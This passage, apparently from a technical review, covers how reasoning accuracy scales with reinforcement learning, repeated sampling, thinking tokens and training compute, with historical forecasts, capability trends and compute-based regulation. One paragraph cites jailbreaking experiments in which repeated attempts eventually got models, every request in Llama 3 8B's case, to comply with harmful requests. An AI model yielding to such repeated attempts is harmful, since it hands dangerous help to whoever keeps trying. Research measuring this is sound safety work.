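| MATH500 | 73% | 87% | 98% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | 16% | 33% | 90% | 83% |
| AIME 2025 | 12% | 24% | 77% | 83% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 20% | 26% | 63% | 64% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 4% | 10% | 34% | 51% |

Pass@1 rose on every test, but pass@1024 rose or fell depending on the test. The AIME results are weak evidence in either direction, because each AIME test has only 30 problems. The drop on AIME 2024 comes from two problems, one of which the base model had solved three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. Lucky guesses could account for so few correct answers.

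The result on BoxNet, a task where the model plans how to move boxes to their targets, is harder to explain away. A different model, Gemma 3, produced no correct plans in 1,024 attempts at one BoxNet problem before training on mathematics, and 749 afterward.

Researchers disagree about what such a result would prove. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) says the limit of a model's reasoning has moved if the model can solve new problems with the same large number of attempts. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that training can produce this result without any new strategy, by making a very rare one common. A model that fails all 1,024 attempts at a problem could still have a true success rate of up to about 0.3%.

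They also used another language model to sort solutions by strategy, taking 16 per problem from before training and 16 from after. The average number of different strategies per problem fell from 3.2 to 2.7, which suggests that training concentrated on fewer of them. But about 13% of the solutions after training used a strategy that was absent from the earlier 16. Some of these strategies may have been new, but one that the base model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 samples 44% of the time.

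In chess, Shen and colleagues could examine the probability the model gave to every legal move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly increased the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three choices, but it also made wrong moves more likely. Pass@16, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts, stayed nearly flat for the larger models, and spending the same compute on more pretraining often improved it more.

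Even if reinforcement learning adds no new abilities, the limits of the base model don't explain where the curves flatten. The Qwen base model solved 66% of the AIME 2024 problems within 64 attempts, few enough that lucky guesses would add little. Its fitted ceiling for a single attempt was only 36% after training on mathematics and 47% when the training included code. Both ceilings are well below 66%, and changing only the training problems moved the ceiling by about ten points.

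The limit matters more for problems that the model never solves during training, because ordinary reinforcement learning has no successful solution to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that the model needs some outside structure before it can learn from rewards on these problems. If a developer added that structure partway through a run, the model could exceed a ceiling fitted to its earlier scores.

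## How does accuracy grow with thinking time and repeated attempts?

On many reasoning tasks, accuracy rises by roughly the same number of points each time a model uses ten times as many tokens to answer, until it levels off. A developer can use those tokens for many independent attempts or for one longer chain of thought. With repeated attempts, the share of problems solved at least once often follows a power law, but the extra attempts help a user only if something can pick out the correct one. On questions that test recall, a little thinking often helps, but much more adds almost nothing.

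### Many attempts at the same problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had models attempt the same mathematics and programming problems up to 10,000 times. They measured coverage (pass@k), the share of problems solved by at least one attempt. On CodeContests, the coverage of a model with 2 billion parameters rose from 0.02% to 7.1%. On MATH, the coverage of a model with 160 million parameters rose from 0.27% to 57%. Some of those MATH successes were probably lucky guesses, since many of the answers are small whole numbers. Models from the same family as the 160-million-parameter model never solved a CodeContests problem, where a program has to pass a set of tests.

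Brown and colleagues fitted this formula to coverage after k attempts:

−log(coverage) = a / k^b

It has the same form as OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding score, with attempts in place of training compute. It fit most models and tasks well, though less closely than scaling laws fit pretraining loss. Within a model family, the curves had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in where they started. Raising coverage from one level to another therefore meant multiplying the number of attempts by about the same factor for weak and strong models.

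### Why the average follows a power law

The formula is puzzling because coverage of a single problem should improve much faster. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. At p = 10%, the probability that every attempt fails is 35% after 10 attempts and 0.003% after 100. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this exponential fall on individual MATH problems, using the same data in which the average across problems followed a power law.

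This is because p varies between problems. Suppose half the problems on a benchmark have a p of 10%, a quarter have 1%, an eighth have 0.1%, and so on. The table shows the share of problems still unsolved.

| Attempts | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 65% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% | 99% | 33% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 0.004% | 37% | 90% | 16% |
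| 10,000 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 0.005% | 37% | 8% |

Every column except the last falls exponentially. The last only halves with each tenfold increase in attempts, which is a power law with b = 0.3, since 10^−0.3 is about one half. After 100 attempts, the model has solved nearly all the problems in the first group, so further progress depends on the harder, smaller groups.

For the general case, suppose that near zero the density of problems with success rate p is C·p^(b−1), where C is a constant. The average failure rate is then the integral of (1 − p)^k · C·p^(b−1) over p. When p is small, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), and substituting x = kp moves k outside the integral:

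average failure rate ≈ C·k^(−b) ∫ x^(b−1) e^(−x) dx = C·Γ(b) / k^b

The gamma function Γ(b) depends only on b. When failures are rare, the failure rate almost equals −log(coverage), which gives the formula that Brown and colleagues fitted. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, a power law in k can arise only if the density near zero has this shape.

Their result also explains an exception that Hughes and colleagues found in 2024 in jailbreaking experiments, which repeatedly tried to make models comply with harmful requests. The success rate against several leading models followed a power law, but against Llama 3 8B it rose faster. Every request eventually worked on that model, so no group of nearly impossible requests slowed the rise in the average success rate.

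The exponent b therefore depends on both the model and the benchmark, and removing the hardest problems would change it. Estimating b is difficult because a model usually fails all 100 of 100 attempts at a problem with a p of 0.1%. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the single-attempt success rates, taking into account how many problems had no successes, and calculate coverage from that distribution. On simulated data, this method estimated b about as well as the usual curve fit did with 100 to 10,000 times as much sampling.

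### Trading attempts for training

Krajewski and colleagues extended their scaling law to cover training compute C and attempts k together:

log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C log k

Q is the pass@k score. The last term accounts for extra attempts helping more when the model had more training compute. Without it, ten times as many attempts would divide −log Q by the same factor for every model. As an invented example, suppose ten times as many attempts divides −log Q by 2.0 for a small model and by 2.5 for a large one. If the small model started at 20% and the large one at 40%, their scores would rise to 45% and 69%.

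The researchers fitted this law to HumanEval scores from models trained with less than 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and given up to 32 attempts. Its predictions for the remaining results, which used more compute or more attempts, were off by an average of 2.8 points. Larger models benefit more, and the derivation above suggests this may be because there are fewer problems on which their success rate is close to zero.

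A larger model uses more compute per attempt, so it isn't always the better choice. Brown and colleagues gave Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters the same total compute for answering. The smaller model had higher coverage on GSM8K and MATH, but the larger one was almost always better on CodeContests. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) optimizes pretraining and repeated sampling together, and finds that it is better to train on more text per parameter than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

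The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, estimates in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that a model needs about 25 times as much compute when answering to match a model trained with ten times as much compute. It needs even more on long, hard tasks, where larger models gain more from each token.

### When nothing can pick the right attempt

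Pass@k assumes that a correct attempt can always be recognized. Tests can check a program and a proof checker can verify a formal proof, but someone who asks a model an ordinary mathematics question usually has no answer to check against. When Brown and colleagues increased Llama 3 8B's attempts per MATH problem from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They also tested automatic ways of choosing one answer per problem, such as taking the most common answer or using a second model to score the attempts. Over the same range, the accuracy of the best method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

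Voting fails when the right answer is rare. If a model gives the right answer 5% of the time and the same wrong answer 30% of the time, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of 100 attempts is right, but the wrong answer almost always wins the vote, and more attempts make that more likely.

Better selection can recover some of the difference. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that its o1 model averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME papers with one attempt, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scoring function chose from 1,000. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert science questions, voting raised the score only from 77.3% to 78.0%. At a programming olympiad that allowed 50 submissions per problem, a version of o1 scored 213 points with a selection strategy and would have averaged 156 by submitting at random. With 10,000 submissions and no selection, it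 scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

Even automatic tests can be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark in which models fix real software, had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same code. On CodeContests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions listed as correct. A model that gets more attempts has more chances to pass a faulty test by luck.

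### Longer thinking

The same OpenAI announcement included the first well-known graph of accuracy against thinking compute. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to produce a long chain of thought, and o1's single-attempt AIME score rose smoothly as it used more compute to think. The horizontal axis was logarithmic, and Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that steady progress on such a chart requires exponentially more compute. If each tenfold increase in tokens adds ten points, going from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens takes 90,000 extra tokens, and the next ten points take another 900,000.

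More recent models show the same pattern on much longer tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cybersecurity tests in which a model works as an agent, running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. It found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, explain the straight line by looking at individual tasks. A model tends to solve each task only after a fairly predictable number of tokens, so its success rate on that task follows a steep sigmoid as the token budget grows. If these thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in the budget lets the model solve about the same number of additional tasks, and the average success rate rises in a straight line on that scale.

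On each task, the chance of success rises more gradually with independent attempts than with longer thinking. When every attempt has the same small chance of success, raising the chance of at least one success from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times as many attempts. Jorgensen and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for serial work varied less than this, so a law fitted to repeated attempts can't simply be applied to longer thinking.

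*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy typical test budgets miss. It tested six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks. The budgets counted everything a model read and wrote. The models could keep submitting new answers, and in half the runs they were told whether each one was correct. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

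| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
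| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Scores on TerminalBench rose little only because the token budget grew by just 37%. All six models were still improving when they ran out of tokens. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because the test used only 12 problems and the gains varied greatly between models.

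These gains also reflect repeated attempts. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they scored only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where the larger budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 points without it.

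Newer models reached higher scores at large budgets mainly because they solved harder tasks and succeeded on them more consistently. They also needed fewer tokens per solution on four of the six benchmarks in this part of the analysis, but not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

### Thinking about a fact

Longer thinking helps less with factual recall. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 models on factual questions without letting them search for information. It varied the length of thinking by changing each model's own settings or, for some open models, by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop. Most models' accuracy barely changed. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, scored almost the same when it used more than eight times as many tokens.

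The first few hundred tokens did help several models. On SimpleQA, a set of short and often obscure factual questions, Zhao and colleagues compared each model's scores with thinking off, or at its minimum, and with a low level of thinking:

| Model | Little or no thinking | Low level of thinking | Average thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 477 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 192 |
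| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 534 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 618 |

GPT-5's gain came partly from declining fewer questions, but its accuracy on the questions it did answer also rose, from 45% without thinking to 74% with it.

Longer thinking often produced more false answers. GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by more than 15 percentage points as its thinking grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. Its chains of thought sometimes started with a tentative guess, followed by made-up details that supported it.

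Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on accuracy for facts that can't be deduced from other facts. If there are m equally likely answers, then however long the model thinks:

error rate ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m

I is the amount of information about the correct answer that the model retained from training. If a model learned nothing about a person's birthday, I is zero and m is 365, so the error rate is at least 88%. Pure guessing would actually be wrong 99.7% of the time, so the limit is loose, but it shows that thinking can't supply a missing fact. A search tool can provide that information. On a set of difficult research questions, more thinking raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% when it could search, and made no difference when it couldn't.

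The limit doesn't apply to facts that a model has stored but can't easily retrieve. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with thinking on and off, and found that thinking raised pass@k on simple factual questions for k up to 100, nearly doubling it in some cases. The gains were no larger on questions labelled as needing several steps, so they probably came from better recall.

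Some of the benefit came from extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its single-attempt accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Accuracy improved with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens, then fell. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found no such benefit from rows of dots on word problems, but the models they tested had not been trained in long reasoning.

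Recalling related facts helped more. When Gekhman and colleagues turned thinking off and gave the model a short list of facts from its own thinking, with any statement of the answer removed, it kept most of the gain in pass@k. But when the model recalled something false while thinking, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) also concludes that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored. Models may not use thinking for recall as well as they could. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), telling gpt-oss-20b to think step by step raised its TriviaQA score by 1.1 points, while the same instruction lowered the MATH scores of three models. Reinforcement learning on factual questions improved recall further.

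These results are consistent with each other if a model recalls the useful facts it has stored fairly early in its thinking and then runs out. In mathematics, however, a model can keep deriving new results from the question itself.

### When longer thinking hurts

Longer thinking can also make a model worse at an easy problem. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models they had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits they had. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended thinking, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it thought for longer. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five irrelevant statements.

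DeepSeek's drop in accuracy is weaker evidence than Claude Opus 4's that length causes errors. DeepSeek's drop appeared when the researchers ranked five answers to the same question by length, and an answer may be long because the model was already having trouble with the question. DeepSeek showed no such drop when the researchers set the thinking budget. Claude Opus 4 got worse under both methods.

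In another task, models predicted students' grades, and longer thinking led some models to rely on irrelevant details instead of sensible assumptions. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt largely fixed this. Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to expose such failures, and found no similar decline on GSM8K or other standard arithmetic tests.

Errors can change in kind even if accuracy stays the same. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, sampled at least 30 answers to most questions and divided the total error into two parts:

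error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far a model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose two models each get 60% of their answers right. One gives the same wrong answer every time to four out of ten questions, so its errors are all bias. The other is right 60% of the time on every question and scatters its wrong answers, so its errors are mostly variance. Taking a majority vote over repeated attempts would bring the second model close to a perfect score but can't help the first.

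On science questions and software tasks, variance accounted for a larger share of error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, which could explain this, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer ones were about as accurate but less consistent. Giving a model a larger thinking budget, by contrast, made its errors slightly more consistent, and so did combining several answers. An unusually long answer is therefore a sign of unreliability, but a smaller budget wouldn't necessarily improve it.

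### Why a score needs its token budget

The same model can have very different reasoning scores at different token budgets, so a score can be placed on a scaling curve only if its budget is known. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures this effect with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, that it completes 80% of the time. On cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

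A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. One simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The token budget also changes the slope of a trend across models, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the past year, the growth in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Scaling laws fitted to reasoning scores have the same problem. If the small models level off at 100,000 tokens but the large one would keep improving up to 10 million, a fit at 100,000 tokens will underestimate what the extra training achieved.

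## How well have extrapolated reasoning scores held up?

Extrapolated reasoning scores have held up fairly well when developers built the larger model the same way as the smaller ones, and very badly when someone found a better method. In 2021, researchers calculated that a language model would need 10^16 parameters to score 80% on GSM8K and 10^35 to score 40% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Fifteen months after the second forecast, a model with 62 billion parameters passed 40% on MATH. Forecasts based on many developers' models, or on release dates, partly account for better methods but go wrong in other ways.

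### Two forecasts from 2021

In the paper that introduced GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues estimated how large a model would need to be to solve 80% of the test problems. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models of different sizes on the training problems and had each model write one solution to every test problem. They then assumed a log-linear trend, in which every tenfold increase in parameters adds the same number of points, and described the extrapolation as naive. They estimated that the model would need 10^16 parameters, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3 model has.

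One score from the paper, 20.6% for the 6-billion-parameter model, is enough to reconstruct the line. Going from 6 billion to 10^16 parameters takes 6.2 tenfold increases, so reaching 80% requires about 9.5 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, the 175-billion-parameter model would score about 35%.

The MATH forecast was based on much less evidence. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, tested GPT-2 models first trained on millions of mathematics exercises. As the models grew from 100 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the score rose from 5.4% to 6.9%, or about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, reaching 40% would take another 26 tenfold increases, to 10^35 parameters. A student who doesn't like mathematics solved 8 of 20 problems from the same test, or 40%.

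Small errors in the scores would have changed this forecast by orders of magnitude. With 5,000 test problems, a score near 7% has a standard error of about a third of a percentage point. If the largest GPT-2 model had scored 7.4% instead of 6.9%, the same calculation would have given 10^28 parameters, ten million times fewer. The paper also tested GPT-3 models with a few examples in the prompt. They scored 3.0% with 13 billion parameters and 5.2% with 175 billion, and extrapolating from those scores gives about 10^29 parameters.

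The program that marks the answers can affect a score as much as the model does. *Skywork-Math* (2024) reports that accuracy on MATH can change by up to 5% depending on which program extracts the final answers. The effect is probably smaller for models that get almost everything wrong, but even a small effect could matter because the 10^35 figure is based on a rise of only 1.5 points.

### How models reached those scores

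A Google model, Minerva, passed 40% on MATH in June 2022. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) made the Minerva models by training PaLM models further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. The models wrote out their steps, and in some tests the researchers used the most common answer from many attempts (up to 256 on MATH and 100 on GSM8K).

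| Parameters | Model | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | PaLM | 1.5% | 4.1% |
| 8 billion | Minerva | 14.1% | 16.2% |
| 8 billion | Minerva with voting | 25.4% | 28.4% |
| 62 billion | PaLM | 4.4% | 33.0% |
| 62 billion | Minerva | 27.6% | 52.4% |
| 62 billion | Minerva with voting | 43.4% | 68.5% |
| 540 billion | PaLM | 8.8% | 56.5% |
| 540 billion | Minerva | 33.6% | 58.8% |
| 540 billion | Minerva with voting | 50.3% | 78.5% |

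On MATH, the new training text mattered more than size. The smallest Minerva model beat the largest PaLM model, which has more than 60 times as many parameters. Voting then added 11 to 17 points.

Repeating the 2021 calculation with each set of models shows how much the forecast depends on the training recipe. Each row's forecast extends a straight line through the scores of the smallest and largest models in the set.

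| Models | Points per tenfold increase in size | Parameters needed for 40% on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, trained on mathematics exercises | 1.3 | 10^35 |
| GPT-3, with examples in the prompt | 1.9 | 10^29 |
| PaLM | 4.1 | 3 × 10^19 |
| Minerva, one answer | 10.9 | 2 × 10^12 |

A forecaster extending the PaLM line in spring 2022 would still have thought 40% was far out of reach. Further training on suitable text cut the estimate of what reaching 40% would require by a factor of more than ten million. The Minerva line may understate the benefit of size, because the largest model saw only 26 billion tokens in this further training, compared with 164 billion for the smallest.

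On GSM8K, by contrast, the technical text raised the largest model's score only from 56.5% to 58.8%. Chain-of-thought prompting had already taken PaLM from 18% to 57%, and voting brought Minerva to 78.5%, just short of the 80% that was forecast to require 10^16 parameters. Nobody has trained a model close to that size. GPT-4 scored 92% in March 2023, after OpenAI had included some of GSM8K's training problems in its pretraining text.

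Both forecasts assumed that the training text, prompt and method would stay the same, although the papers contained evidence that changing these could change the result. Cobbe and colleagues found that using a second model to pick the best of 100 solutions improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger. That would lower the reconstructed line's estimate from 10^16 parameters to about 3 × 10^14. They also thought GPT-3 could probably reach 80% with more training problems, though it would need at least 100 times as many. *TinyGSM* later showed that extra training problems could greatly improve even a much smaller model.

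In the MATH paper, training on mathematics exercises let a model with 100 million parameters match one 130 times larger. But having models write out the steps lowered accuracy, so nobody could have predicted from those results how useful chains of thought would be a year later.

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that mathematics would need new algorithms because relying on larger models alone would be impractical. This conclusion was largely right. Their forecast that models would need 10^35 parameters to reach 40% accuracy was mainly an argument for it, not an estimate of when models would reach that score.

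Extrapolating along a straight line was a separate weakness, because accuracy on multi-step problems can stay low over a wide range of model sizes and then climb quickly. A line fitted to the flat part greatly overestimates the size needed to reach a given score. The more successful forecasts of Delphi's loss and GPT-4's coding score avoided both problems because their developers kept the training recipe fixed and extrapolated a quantity that improved more regularly than accuracy.

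### Laws fitted across released models

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) also looked for a single law that covers many training recipes, without training any models themselves. They collected the scores of 77 released base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval.

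Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so a few numbers can summarize all eight scores. Ruan and colleagues found these numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted averages that best capture the differences between models. The first average, which covers all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variation. Adding a second that emphasizes mathematics and code, and a third that mostly reflects programming, brought the total to about 97%. The researchers treat the three as measures of general, reasoning and programming ability.

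The law has two parts:

S = θ log C + ν

log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

C is training compute, and S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the three abilities. Each ability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the constants θ and ν differ between model families. The second equation is a sigmoid whose constants depend on the benchmark and are the same for every family. A better training recipe therefore gives a model more ability for the same compute, but two models with the same abilities should get the same score on a benchmark even if they come from different families.

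Suppose that general ability rises by one unit per tenfold increase in compute in two model families. Family A reaches a level of 3 at 10^22 FLOPs and family B at 10^23. Family B then always needs ten times the compute to match family A, so a 10^24-FLOP model from family B should perform like a 10^23-FLOP model from family A. Ruan and colleagues use this method to convert each model's compute to the amount that a Llama 2 model would need to match it.

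They fitted the law to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, 8.4 × 10^22 FLOPs, and tested it on 30 larger ones. Four of the tests were BIG-bench tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, such as three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. The three abilities predicted much more accurately than compute alone when scores would rise. For the two arithmetic tasks, they fitted only models trained with less than a quarter of the usual compute limit, since many of the others already had close to perfect scores.

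The researchers also published their formulas in May 2024. By September, developers had released 20 new models to test them on, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and the formulas still predicted scores accurately. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to old models, because the researchers couldn't adjust the formulas to match the new results.

The method also predicted how much a chain of thought would help. Ruan and colleagues fitted separate GSM8K curves for direct answers, chains of thought, and a vote among five chains of thought. They left GSM8K out of the ability measures to avoid predicting it from itself. Curves fitted to weak models predicted the scores of stronger ones well in all three cases. Chains of thought improved much more with scale than voting did.

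Training text also affected the result. Microsoft's Phi models, trained partly on synthetic text, began to benefit from chains of thought at lower compute than other families but improved more slowly after that. Models trained mainly on code behaved similarly. A general curve can therefore give a wrong estimate of when an unusual family will start to reason well, even if it works for most models.

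The researchers held out the top 10% of models on each of two benchmarks that test models as agents. They predicted GPT-4's results accurately from models that scored more than ten points lower. Programming ability was especially important in these predictions.

However, predicting GPT-4's performance as an agent required GPT-4's own scores on the ordinary benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues can therefore estimate the result of an expensive test from cheaper ones, but only for a model that exists. To forecast an untrained model, a developer first has to extrapolate how ability grows with compute in that model's family. The trend was nearly a straight line within most families, but each family has only a few models, and a new training recipe can change it. The law also doesn't account for test questions that leak into training data. The researchers tested it with only a little extra computing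 at answer time, so it may not apply to models that think at length.

A later study, *Prescriptive Scaling* (2026), examined whether the best score that models reach with a given amount of training compute changes over time. That score was mostly stable, except in mathematics, where it kept rising. Forecasts based on compute therefore seem to go out of date sooner for mathematics than for other subjects, as the 2021 forecasts did.

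### Trends by date

Many forecasts predict scores from a model's release date instead of its training compute. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares the two approaches for agents. Some of its forecasts predict the score directly, while others first predict an overall measure of ability like the one Ruan and colleagues extracted.

A compute law estimates what happens if a developer uses more compute and changes nothing else. A trend by date combines larger budgets with better algorithms, better training text, reinforcement learning and longer thinking. It continues only if their combined progress keeps the same pace. In the simplest case, the yearly gain in a score is:

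yearly gain = b (log₁₀ g + log₁₀ a)

Here b is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds, and g is the yearly growth in training compute. Algorithmic progress, a, is the factor by which the compute needed for the same result falls each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale and estimates that a is about six.

Suppose b is 10 points and training compute grows fourfold a year. The score then rises by about 14 points a year, 8 of them from better algorithms. If compute stopped growing, the score would still rise by 8 points a year, but someone who attributed all 14 points to compute would expect no progress.

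The best-known trend by date comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. METR measures the horizon at a 50% success rate, whereas the AISI figures in the previous section used 80%. METR's horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

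The choice of tasks has a large effect on the estimated growth rate. When METR (2026) updated its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. This raises the implied growth over a year from about 10-fold to about 17-fold. The new tasks lowered the estimates for older models, such as GPT-4, and raised those for newer ones, which made the trend line steeper.

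METR's time horizons also come from tasks that a program can score. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do substantially worse when testers judge the whole result instead. The trend is good evidence of progress on such tasks, but it doesn't show that models can handle any job that takes a person 27 hours.

Trends by date can also speed up. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several trend curves by how well they predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. A straight line fitted in early 2024 would soon have given predictions that were too low, because developers had found a new way to improve their models.

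Even pretraining loss, which is predictable from compute, can depart from its trend over time. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, the loss falls about as much in seven months as it did in the previous four years. The new slope is uncertain because it rests on so few models, but a forecaster who extended the old one would have greatly underestimated the progress. This is consistent with the scaling law for loss, which has no term for the date and assumes a fixed training recipe.

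Even experts on these trends have underestimated progress. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra of METR published forecasts for 2026. A month later, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her software engineering forecasts already looked much too conservative.

AI may now be speeding up the trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate is right, a fixed doubling time will tend to underestimate progress until something else slows it.

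### Rules based on training compute

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra safety measures. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26. Compute is convenient for this purpose because a developer can calculate it before training begins, and it doesn't depend on which benchmarks a regulator chooses.

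Such a rule assumes that compute is a good guide to capability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that governments wrote their rules assuming that larger-scale pretraining is the way to more advanced AI. Models that gain much of their ability from reasoning at answer time weaken that assumption, since a rule based on training compute doesn't count the compute used for that reasoning.

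As algorithms improve, a fixed compute threshold misses more. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOPs today will take 10^25 in about 15 months and less than 3 × 10^24 in two years. To keep covering the same ability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold at the same rate, which would bring in many more models, including some that pose little risk.

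This already seems to be happening with recent models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. If those figures cover all the training that SB 53 counts, these models fall below its compute threshold.

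Kaplan adds that public estimates of the models' training compute have usually been too high. Regulators therefore can't rely on them to tell which models cross a compute threshold. Kaplan says compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, though researchers can now do much more with the same amount.

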